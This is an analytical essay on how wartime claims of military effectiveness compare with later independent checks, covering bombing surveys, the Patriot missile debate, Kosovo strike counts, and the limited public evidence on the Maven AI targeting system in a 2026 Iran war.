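Some airmen blamed disappointing results in Korea on the way the United States had used its strategic bombers. Captain Robert McDonnell made this argument in 1953 in the *Air University Quarterly Review*, the Air Force's professional journal, and warned against drawing the wrong lessons from the war. President Truman did confine the war to Korea, where the bombers had few industrial targets because the enemy's weapons came largely from China and the Soviet Union. But an officer who reasoned this way could take success in Germany as proof that strategic bombing worked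 and blame failure in Korea on political interference, so no result would count as evidence against bombing.

The same argument returned after Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, which aimed to gradually increase pressure on the country's leaders. Air officers thought the restrictions on the campaign made it ineffective. In 1972 they were able to attack on a much larger scale in two campaigns called Linebacker, and North Vietnam returned to negotiations. Richard Nixon, who had ordered the Linebacker attacks as president, said in 1988 that similar bombing in 1969 would have ended the war that year.

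Gentile rejects this inference, and the historian Earl Tilford calls the belief that Linebacker won the war an "unhealthy" myth. The aims of 1972 were limited to letting American forces leave and obtaining a ceasefire. North Vietnam accepted a ceasefire under which the Americans withdrew, but this does not show that its leaders would have given up the war three years earlier. An outside inquiry could have examined the matter while the commanders' memories were fresh, although its members could not have questioned the North Vietnamese leaders.

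Gentile attributes the lack of such an inquiry partly to airmen finding the experience, in Tilford's words, "ambiguous and not amenable to school solutions", but that ambiguity should have been a reason to investigate. Air Force historians analysed both wars, but civilians leading an inquiry might have asked whether the service had prepared for the wrong kind of war.

The bombers might have kept their role even after a critical report, because their main task in both periods was to deter the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Evidence from a limited war against a poor country had little bearing on whether they could do that.

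### The Gulf War Air Power Survey

On 11 January 1991, days before the bombing of Iraq began, Air Force Colonel John Warden proposed an independent study like the one after the Second World War. He had devised the original plan for the air campaign and expected it to succeed. Many senior officers preferred to keep control and suggested three studies under the Vice Chief of Staff of the Air Force, one by the service's historians, one by research institutes such as RAND, and one by Tactical Air Command.

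Donald Rice, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force, heard this plan on 24 July 1991 and worried that it would produce "pabulum". He told the meeting that "even a hint that we cooked the books" would destroy the value of the work. The next day he telephoned Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, and invited him to direct an independent survey. More than 100 civilian and military analysts worked on it until January 1993 and wrote five volumes.

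Cohen's survey had several safeguards that the earlier Survey had lacked. Civilians led all but one of his task forces, and most of the leaders had doctorates in history or political science. He insisted on an "audit trail" of footnotes, essays on sources and open statements of uncertainty, so that readers could trace a claim to the document behind it. He also edited out boasting. When a draft described retreating Iraqis as "poltroons" who had received their just deserts, he told his staff that such language was unacceptable.

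A Review Committee of scholars, statesmen and retired officers criticised the work. Its chairman was Paul Nitze, who had written the disputed early-surrender statement about Japan in 1946. One of its historians, Richard Kohn, warned the analysts to be careful about claiming what would have happened otherwise. The committee included a retired general or admiral from each of the Air Force, Navy and Army, so no service could expect praise for itself to pass unnoticed. But it formally met only twice, the second time in the month the work ended.

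The staff were less independent than their qualifications suggest. Barry Watts, who led the task force on the campaign's effects, had flown 218 combat missions over Vietnam as an Air Force officer. The executive director, Colonel Emery Kiraly, had been Warden's deputy while Warden's office drew up the first plan for bombing Iraq. One of the campaign's planners therefore helped run the inquiry into it, much as Perera had done in the earlier Survey after recommending targets in Germany. Gentile nevertheless judges that the inquiry resisted the Air Force's efforts to influence its conclusions.

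The published volumes mostly support him. Watts and his co-author Thomas Keaney declined to say whether air attack alone would have driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, or how long that would have taken, calling these questions "no more than matters of speculation". They also argued against the belief that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had changed the nature of war. Williamson Murray, who wrote most of the volume on operations, considered the air campaign decisive but thought it had succeeded "only because the time and air assets" available were almost limitless. In the volume on command, Thomas Hone and his colleagues credited the Air Force with an overwhelming victory but found that its new technology had created new problems in managing aircraft.

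Keaney and Watts documented their sources well and had satellite images of bombed targets, but they could not question Iraqi leaders or read their prewar plans. They acknowledged that this limited what they could say about Iraqi intentions. The gap was serious because the effectiveness of the bombing depended partly on whether it had changed those leaders' decisions.

At a review session in June 1992, colleagues suggested that they compare their work with the Survey of the 1940s to "validate" it. Gentile thinks the comparison distracted from the missing evidence. It was also unfair to Galbraith. They described his report as narrowly concerned with economic statistics, although he had traced how damage to one industry spread to others. Even an accurate comparison with Germany could not have shown what Iraqi officials were thinking in February 1991.

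Rice had asked for conclusions about the Air Force's future, but in August 1992 Cohen told the Review Committee that although the analysts were aware of policy issues, the volumes would not "make specific recommendations for future policy". The Air Force had already carried out its largest reorganisation in decades that June, when it abolished both Strategic Air Command and Tactical Air Command and put most of their combat aircraft under a single new command. The survey was still in draft, so it could have influenced the reorganisation only through preliminary findings or conversations.

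The Air Force historian Richard Hallion made a bolder claim in his 1992 book *Storm Over Iraq*, writing that air power had become "the dominant form of military power" and should be the basis of defence policy. The Army had one of its generals write its account of the war, and he concluded that land combat was ultimately decisive. Each service kept its main role, although only the Air Force had submitted to an outside inquiry.

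The Air Force did not routinely put its postwar assessments under civilian oversight. After the 1999 war over Kosovo, an Air Force general, Joseph Ralston, headed the study of the air campaign. Gentile, writing the following year, saw no sign that civilians directly oversaw it.

### Verdict, sponsor or substitute?

The findings were a poor guide to the outcomes in these cases. The 1919 survey favoured bombardment, but Congress kept the airmen in the Army. Zuckerman's unit had a low opinion of the city raids that had been Bomber Command's main work, but the government bought new bombers. The Army abolished the tank destroyers although they had fought well enough. The Gulf case was the only one in which a favourable assessment coincided with a secure role, and the Air Force's role was not in danger.

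The sponsor's identity explains more when we also know whether the sponsor controlled the role. Gorrell could start a survey, but he could not write the law of 1920. The Army studied its tank destroyers and also had the power to disband them. After Korea, the Air Force had a large budget for its preferred mission and no outside body was demanding an inquiry, so it could continue as before. A sponsor with this much control usually gets the outcome it wants, but we can't predict from its control which outcome that will be. The Army gave up one of its own branches, while the Air Force protected its bombers.

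The availability of a substitute fits the cases best. The tank destroyers disappeared when tanks could do their work, and the V-bombers lost the nuclear role when the Royal Navy had submarines that could perform it. It fits 1920 less well, because no other organisation could have bombed distant cities, and the War Department did not think the job needed doing. We therefore have to ask whether the people in charge want a role performed before asking whether anyone else can perform it.

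A substitute does not always displace the older force. The United States had Polaris submarines at sea in 1960, years before Britain did, but it kept its nuclear bombers and also added land-based missiles. Britain most likely differed because it could less easily afford to maintain several nuclear forces at once.

Hindsight also partly shapes what counts as a substitute. In 1945 a tank destroyer officer could have argued that tanks were too slow, too expensive or too busy supporting infantry to take over his job. If the Army had kept his branch, a historian might now cite those arguments to show that no substitute existed. A fairer test would ask people to judge the substitutes before they knew what had happened to each force.

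Five cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much. They come from only two countries, four of them concern bombing, and all of them left enough records for historians to study. Many small units have probably disappeared after a war without any assessment, and this comparison would miss them. The most useful missing case is a force that failed badly in an independent assessment when its government still wanted the job done and had nobody else to do it. If the government still took the role away, that would be good evidence that an assessment can decide a role even when there is no rival or replacement.

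## How far do wartime claims differ from what later checks find?

Later checks usually find much less destruction than a force claimed during the war, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Part of the difference comes from errors in the original claim. The rest comes from the check, which may have covered only some of the strikes, taken place after the wreckage was gone, or counted something other than what the force had claimed.

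### Night photographs in 1941

Early in the Second World War, British bomber crews had little evidence beyond their own reports of what they had hit on night raids. In a Cabinet briefing paper covering June and July 1941, the Royal Air Force claimed that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets, according to War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids*.

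By then the Air Ministry was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. Fandom's online encyclopedia entry *Butt Report* quotes the findings he circulated on 18 August. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr. War History Online gives an overall figure of one in five, perhaps because it also counts aircraft whose crews admitted they had not found the target.

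Butt's test was generous, because a circle with a radius of five miles covers almost 80 square miles, and an aircraft could pass even if all its bombs fell in open country. The Survey later judged American accuracy by a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet.

The problem persisted for some time after it was known. When Bomber Command attacked Essen, Dortmund, Cologne and Hamburg in April 1942, its photographs still rarely showed the target, according to the official Canadian history on the Government of Canada website.

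A photograph of this kind shows where an aircraft was but not what its bombs destroyed, so anyone judging a raid by photographs alone can underestimate the damage. The same history describes a later raid on Berlin in which only 5 of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. The bombers nevertheless caused considerable destruction, because Berlin was so large that bombs could miss the aiming point by miles and still land on buildings.

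### Trucks in Laos

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to stop North Vietnam from sending supplies south through Laos. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, proposed a barrier costing about $1 billion, which would include microphones dropped from aircraft to locate targets for bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* explains that the code name for the sensor technology came to stand for the whole programme.

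The sensors could detect a convoy at night but could not count the wrecks after an attack, so the Air Force relied heavily on its aircrews for that count. A wartime Air Force report on operations in Laos, available online as CHECO (2020), gives figures for the B-57G, one of the bombers hunting trucks there in 1970 and 1971. Its crews reported destroying or damaging about 0.72 trucks per sortie during a 90-day evaluation and 2.0 per sortie in the two months after it. Over the whole campaign, they claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 1,900 trucks, and they listed fewer than 100 of those as only damaged.

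Crews classified about 95% of the trucks they hit as destroyed, which is hard to judge from a fast aircraft in the dark. The report's writer thought the small number of trucks listed as only damaged made the results "even more impressive", but it could also be a sign that crews were overstating their kills. The writer also noted a sharp rise in secondary fires and explosions. Fires are weaker evidence, because the crews' standard load included four incendiary bombs, which would burn whether or not they had hit a truck. Explosions are better evidence because they suggest that something on the ground blew up.

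American investigators could not check on the ground because North Vietnamese troops held the roads. Declassified CIA papers record that in October 1970 Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, asked the agency for another kind of check, its best estimate of how much of the supplies the campaign had stopped. This was a closer measure of effectiveness than the truck count, since North Vietnam could repair or replace a truck and send the next load in it.

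### The Patriot's falling score

The Patriot was an anti-aircraft missile that the US Army had adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War it was used against Iraqi Scuds modified to fly further and faster than the original Soviet design. About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot units fired at about 44 of them, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by physicists (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

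On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory of Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). Official figures for interceptions then fell for more than a year.

| Date | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100%, then 41 of 42 |
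| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, a summary of a congressional investigation, gives the Army's last figure as 52%. The 59% figure is probably higher because it is based on a broader definition of success. It represents 26 successes in 44 engagements, but in four of those successes the Army believed only that the Patriot had diverted the Scud or weakened its explosion. If those four are not counted as successes, the rate is 50%. The Army had high confidence in success in only 25% of the engagements.

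The Army had little good data. Patriot units did not routinely record their engagements, apparently because officers feared that the recorders would make the system malfunction. The computer displayed a "probable kill" when a missile detonated where the system had calculated the target should be. But the fuse could detonate the missile at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still display a "probable kill".

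The Army therefore also relied on damage reports from the ground. Richard Davis of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described their flaws to the committee in *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992). The main study covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on 24 days of work by one engineer. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. The study counted a kill wherever he had no warhead damage to report, although some units had never searched for damage. A photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

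In September the same agency reported on the Army's revised figures. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9% of engagements, and weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, in another 16% (GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992)). The House committee then went further than the auditors, writing that there was a strong case that Patriots had hit "only 9 percent" of the warheads. Strong evidence for four kills does not show that the other 40 engagements failed, and the auditors thought nobody could know the success rate with any precision.

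Like the Patriot, the F-117 stealth aircraft did worse in the Gulf War than claimed. *Time*'s *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reported that internal Pentagon studies put its hit rate at 60% instead of 90%. GAO's wider review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), found that many claims by manufacturers and the Defense Department were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

### What the television pictures showed

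Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, used television footage that the Army had set aside. Crews had filmed many of the interceptions from hotel roofs, and Postol (1992) estimated in his testimony to the House committee that he had footage of roughly 30% of them.

Postol and his colleague George Lewis looked for the first video frame showing a Patriot's fireball and measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud. They measured it in steps, each equal to the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next. The cameras took 30 frames a second and a Scud at a typical interception height flew at about 2 kilometres a second, so a step was about 70 metres when the camera saw the Scud from the side. The Patriot could have exploded at any time since the previous frame, so the measured gap could be off by up to one step. Postol and Lewis therefore called an attempt a clear miss only when the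 gap was at least three steps. Even after subtracting one step for timing, the Patriot had missed by well over 100 metres, when it needed to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it.

By October 1992 Postol had counted 31 interception attempts on film. He classified 24 as clear misses, thought two or three might be hits and saw no sign of a destroyed warhead. The GAO then asked experts about his method and concluded in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that the tapes were not a reliable way to determine how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. The cameras were too slow, the pictures lacked depth, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. The GAO did not do its own technical review of the tapes.

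Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the method without remeasuring the tapes. They agreed that the videos could not give exact distances but thought they could show a very large miss. They also compared the results with the Army's, whose 59% success rate meant 18 failures in 44 engagements. Postol and Lewis had by then scored 27 to 29 engagements and found at least 26 failures. The two sets of figures could not both be right, even if every unfilmed Patriot engagement had succeeded.

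Two Raytheon engineers and the physicist Peter Zimmerman replied that the test was almost impossible to pass (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, 1999). They accepted 8 of the 29 failures as real, in which the Scud had done extensive damage. Another 12 had been judged failures mainly because of a flash where the Scud landed, which Postol and Lewis took for an exploding warhead. The critics argued that burning fuel or the force of the impact could also make a flash, and that an intact Scud hit the ground with more than twice the energy of its explosive. They also wrote that in two apparent clear misses, investigators had recovered Scud debris that contained Patriot parts or holes made by Patriot fragments.

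The objection about flashes is weaker for Scuds that broke up, as most did. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that the impact of a detached warhead released less than a tenth as much energy as its explosive would. But the critics also cited tests in which much smaller objects made bright flashes, so a flash alone does not prove that there was an explosion. The recovered debris is a more serious problem for Postol and Lewis because it suggests that a Patriot that appeared to miss could still hit the Scud, although it does not prove that the Scud's warhead was disabled.

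If only eight failures are certain, the Army's figure of 18 remains possible. But Israeli evidence suggests a much lower success rate. Moshe Arens, the former defence minister, and General Dan Shomron, the wartime chief of staff, said in 1993 that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. A study using both the tapes and the Army's classified scores might have settled much of the argument. The American Physical Society offered to do one in 1994, but the Defense Department replied that it would add little.

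### Tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 79 days to drive its forces out of Kosovo. When the war ended, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave figures for the Yugoslav equipment destroyed from the air. A team from the US and other NATO air forces then searched Kosovo for weeks on foot and by helicopter. *Newsweek* obtained some of the team's results and published them in May 2000, and Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* repeats the comparison between those results and Shelton's figures.

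| Equipment | Shelton's claim | Found destroyed by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | Up to 450 | 20 |

Searchers found evidence of 58 successful strikes, while NATO had "confirmed" 744 (Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*).

*Newsweek* accused the Air Force of suppressing the report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, the Air Force answered that the document was a working draft on mobile targets, dated 3 August 1999. In September 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had already published a lower count than Shelton's. He said that aircraft had hit 93 tanks and self-propelled guns, and that investigators had physical evidence of 26 destroyed. A British minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000) divides the 26 into 14 tanks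 and 12 self-propelled guns, so Clark's figure probably included the tanks in *Newsweek*'s story.

The main dispute is over the other 67 vehicles, which NATO's assessors accepted on the basis of "multiple sources", including tracks on the ground, as The Independent reported at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) defends this method by noting that the search team could examine only equipment still in Kosovo. The Yugoslav army had weeks to remove damaged vehicles, so the 14 tanks are a minimum.

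The estimate of 93 is also open to doubt. According to a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine defending *Newsweek*, pilots had claimed 181 hits on tanks. One group of analysts judged 124 of them plausible and another judged 110 plausible, but the assessment team could make a case for only 77. The team reached 93 by deciding that 16 strikes first logged as repeated hits on the same vehicles had hit different ones. That may have been correct, but the letter's writer had reason to doubt that the result was "conservative".

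Clark also argued that NATO had "struck enough", because the war had ended on NATO's terms. This claim about effectiveness could be true even if the aircraft had destroyed only 14 tanks, so the Yugoslav withdrawal does not confirm the higher count.

### Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in written testimony in 2026 that the strikes had "obliterated" the uranium enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), the Trump administration offered little evidence that it had destroyed the facilities.

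Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), supported the second part of her statement when he told the UN Security Council in 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at the damaged facilities since June 2025. Few dispute that the strikes did severe harm. LBC's *Nuclear watchdog 'increasingly concerned' about underground Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) describes the known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged.

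The dispute is now mainly about what survived. Before the attacks, Iran had declared 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) say this might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Grossi believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, but his inspectors cannot confirm this. They also do not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

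Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors into any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025 (The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*). It refused them access again in June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). That month the IAEA said in a confidential report that it had no information on the enriched uranium and could not carry out its duties there (Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)).

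"Obliterated" may therefore fairly describe some buildings, but it is unproven for the programme as a whole. Even a full inspection might no longer settle how well the 2025 strikes worked, because the United States and Israel attacked again from February 2026 and inspectors would have to work out which campaign caused which damage.

### How honest people overcount

The House committee thought that President Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf, his commander in the Gulf, probably did not know that their claims about the Patriot were false, an example of how large errors can build up without anyone lying.

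Double counting is the simplest way that wartime claims become inflated. Patriot operators several times reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. If two batteries fire at one Scud and both see it break up, each can sincerely report a kill, and the total will include two. Pilots in Kosovo likewise claimed vehicles that other pilots had already hit. NATO cut its figures partly for this reason and partly because some targets were decoys (CBS News (1999)). A pilot who flew there recalls in NDU Press (2019) that the number of decoys grew as the war went on.

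Decoys can also be accidental. The modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell, scattering debris around the warhead. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets. An operator who saw a Patriot explode on schedule could not easily tell whether it had attacked a warhead or an empty fuel tank.

Reports can also change as people pass them on. An officer compiling a Patriot spreadsheet from telephone calls sometimes recorded a warhead as destroyed when, according to the notes of the call, the Scud had been diverted. He told the auditors he had only wanted to keep his colleagues informed, but the Army later used his spreadsheet as evidence of Patriot's performance.

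Witnesses are unreliable too, especially under stress. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, the congressional analyst Hildreth (1992) cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One of its operators pressed a wrong button 23 times and later reported pressing the right one a few times. The ship's radar tapes also showed that officers had wrongly remembered whether the airliner was climbing or descending.

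Looking at cases where nobody used the weapon can catch some of these mistakes. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed with unexploded warheads. The Army would have treated the same facts as evidence of a kill if a Patriot had been nearby.

Rewards for success push such errors towards overstating a weapon's effectiveness, so they do not cancel out as random errors might. Hildreth found that the Army tended to resolve gaps and contradictions in favour of a kill. The analysts came largely from the Patriot's program office and Raytheon, and the missile's reputation had helped to justify money for improving it. An analyst in that position can inflate the number of kills just by checking reported misses more carefully than reported hits.

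Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's program office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study its performance after a war. The Raytheon engineers, who disputed much of their review, agreed almost completely with its lessons. But Sullivan's group also wanted the people who knew a system best to be closely involved in studying it during a war, because Raytheon and the Army had fixed several of the Patriot's faults within weeks.

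### What a favourable report is worth

A report from an interested party is evidence, but it may be very weak. Suppose that half of 200 weapons work, and that operators report favourably on 95% of the weapons that work and 80% of those that don't. They will praise 95 working weapons and 80 others, so 95 of the 175 favourable reports will be correct. A favourable report should therefore raise our confidence that a weapon works from 50% to only about 54%.

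If an independent inspector reports favourably on 90% of the weapons that work and 20% of those that do not, the inspector praises 90 good weapons and 20 bad ones. About 82% of the praised weapons (90 of 110) therefore work. The inspector misses more good weapons than the operators do, but a favourable report from the inspector is much stronger evidence that a weapon works, because bad weapons seldom get one.

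After a favourable report, the odds that a weapon works are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the weapon works divided by its chance if the weapon does not. The ratio is about 1.19 for the operators and 4.5 for the inspector, so it would take nine independent favourable reports from operators to match one from the inspector. When a general at a briefing and a president in a speech repeated a battery's claim of a kill, the public still had only one piece of evidence.

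These percentages are invented. In practice, the 80% is the hardest to estimate, because someone would have to find past cases in which a weapon clearly failed and count how often its operators praised it anyway.

On the same figures, an unfavourable report from the operators is much more informative than a favourable one. Operators criticise 5 of the 100 working weapons and 20 of the 100 others, so a critical report should lower our confidence that a weapon works from 50% to 20%. The Army's admissions that it had overstated the Patriot's success were therefore better evidence than its original claims.

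## Who supplies the evidence on how AI systems have performed in recent wars?

Most of the public evidence comes from the armed forces that use the systems and the officials who run the programmes. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces have used to find and choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. As with the Patriot in 1991, senior officers have announced impressive figures that few people outside the military can check. Auditors examining the Patriot could at least start from a list of the engagements in which soldiers had fired it, but when reporters asked whether AI had helped choose the target of a 2024 American air strike, the military said it could not tell.

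### How Maven proposes targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear for only a moment. Newsmax reports that more than 3,000 Google employees protested their company's involvement, and that Google let the contract expire. The data company Palantir later became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, other sensor data and intelligence reports on a single map.

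Computer vision software marks possible targets, such as vehicles and buildings, in images. The system combines these detections with other intelligence to propose and rank targets. It then compares the available aircraft and weapons and offers a commander options for each strike. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, Anthropic's language model Claude helps turn the data into recommendations of what to hit and with which weapon. A human still makes the final decision.

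By March 2026 the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials considered replacing Claude with models from Google, OpenAI or xAI, and contractors expected removing it to take months. Anyone who later assesses Maven's performance in Iran will therefore have to find out which model it was using each day.

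Officials have said much less about what happens after a strike. It is unclear whether Maven or another AI tool also assesses battle damage in Iran. If one does, the software that proposed a target may also be used to help judge whether the attack succeeded.

### Speed and success

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East, counted more than 13,000 targets struck by early April, including 1,000 on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, puts the period at 38 days in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The average was therefore about 340 targets a day.

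Maven's share of this total is less certain. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. But Mehr News Agency, an Iranian state outlet, reports in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had played any part in targeting in Iran, and that she needed to know this "for a fact". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

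Commanders have said more about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Timestamps could confirm such a claim, but it concerns performance rather than effectiveness. Even the 1,000 targets struck on the first day are weak evidence of what Maven added, because planners can list targets long before a war begins, and the number of available aircraft and missiles limits how many they can hit. To measure Maven's contribution, an investigator would have to estimate how many targets the same forces would have struck without it.

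Cooper also said that American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a *Newsweek* analysis published almost nine months after the war began, describes Iran as still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", but that does not by itself show that American forces had won.

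Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told *Newsweek* that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves open whether striking more targets faster will win the war. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, similarly judges that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI.

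These criticisms apply to the strategy more than to the software. The former officials in *Newsweek*'s own analysis thought the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended, so the headline's charge of betrayal goes too far. If bombing could not have made Iran's government give in, better target lists would not have changed the outcome.

### A permanent role after nine days of war

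On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained the memo, in which Feinberg argued that the new status would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop the system and integrate it across the forces. Aaj News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the change was due to take effect by the end of September.

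Feinberg therefore made the decision before anyone could have properly assessed Maven's performance in Iran. He may have relied on earlier experience, since Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military was already using the system in every regional command. It is unclear whether anyone independent had assessed its accuracy before he decided. The Defense Department's inspector general reported on Maven in January 2022, but Inside Defense describes that review as a check on whether officials had followed the rules for monitoring the project's contracts, and such a check can't show whether the software finds the right targets.

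Feinberg's reason was respectable, since software that every command depends on needs a steady budget. A program of record is also easier for Congress to examine. But Maven already has its role, so officials considering a later unfavourable report on Maven in Iran would have to take that role away. Unlike the Army when it abolished its tank destroyers, they would first have to find a replacement or return to slower methods.

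### Which strikes used AI?

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian. This appeared to be the first time any military had admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in air strikes, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

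Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports two answers that a spokesman for the American operation gave when Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error. He first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The answers are hard to reconcile, because an investigator who cannot tell whether AI played a part has little basis for ruling it out.

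Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of the military's own assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Even with access to all of these assessments, a postwar inquiry might therefore be unable to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not.

Newer records may be better. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, said his agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made by AI. The label could help investigators trace later strikes if it stays attached when analysts turn an intelligence report into a target file.

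| Record of American strikes | Who or what makes it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets struck | CENTCOM | Totals |
| Detections and recommended targets | Maven, from sensor data and intelligence | Demonstrations, but not the wartime records |
| Approval of a strike | Officers | Very little, unless someone leaks it |
| Assessments of civilian harm | Military investigators | Some, often after pressure from Congress or the press |
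| Counts of reported civilian deaths | Airwars and other monitors | Published figures and case records |

People make most of the records that outsiders can read, and the military keeps the records that would show what the software did. Congress can partly change this. In a report that Congress required, now available online, the Defense Department accepts that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026)).

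Access has also worsened in places. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. It still publishes a count of its strikes in Somalia, but the public can no longer see what the command believes those strikes did.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

The most ambitious outside attempt to measure Maven's effects also concerns Somalia. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military introduced the system's computer vision at Baledogle Airbase there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study, compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. The Intercept co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven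 Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, strikes killed at least 0.39 civilians each on average. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in the rate to 0.52 deaths per strike.

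That higher rate is weak evidence about Maven's accuracy. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

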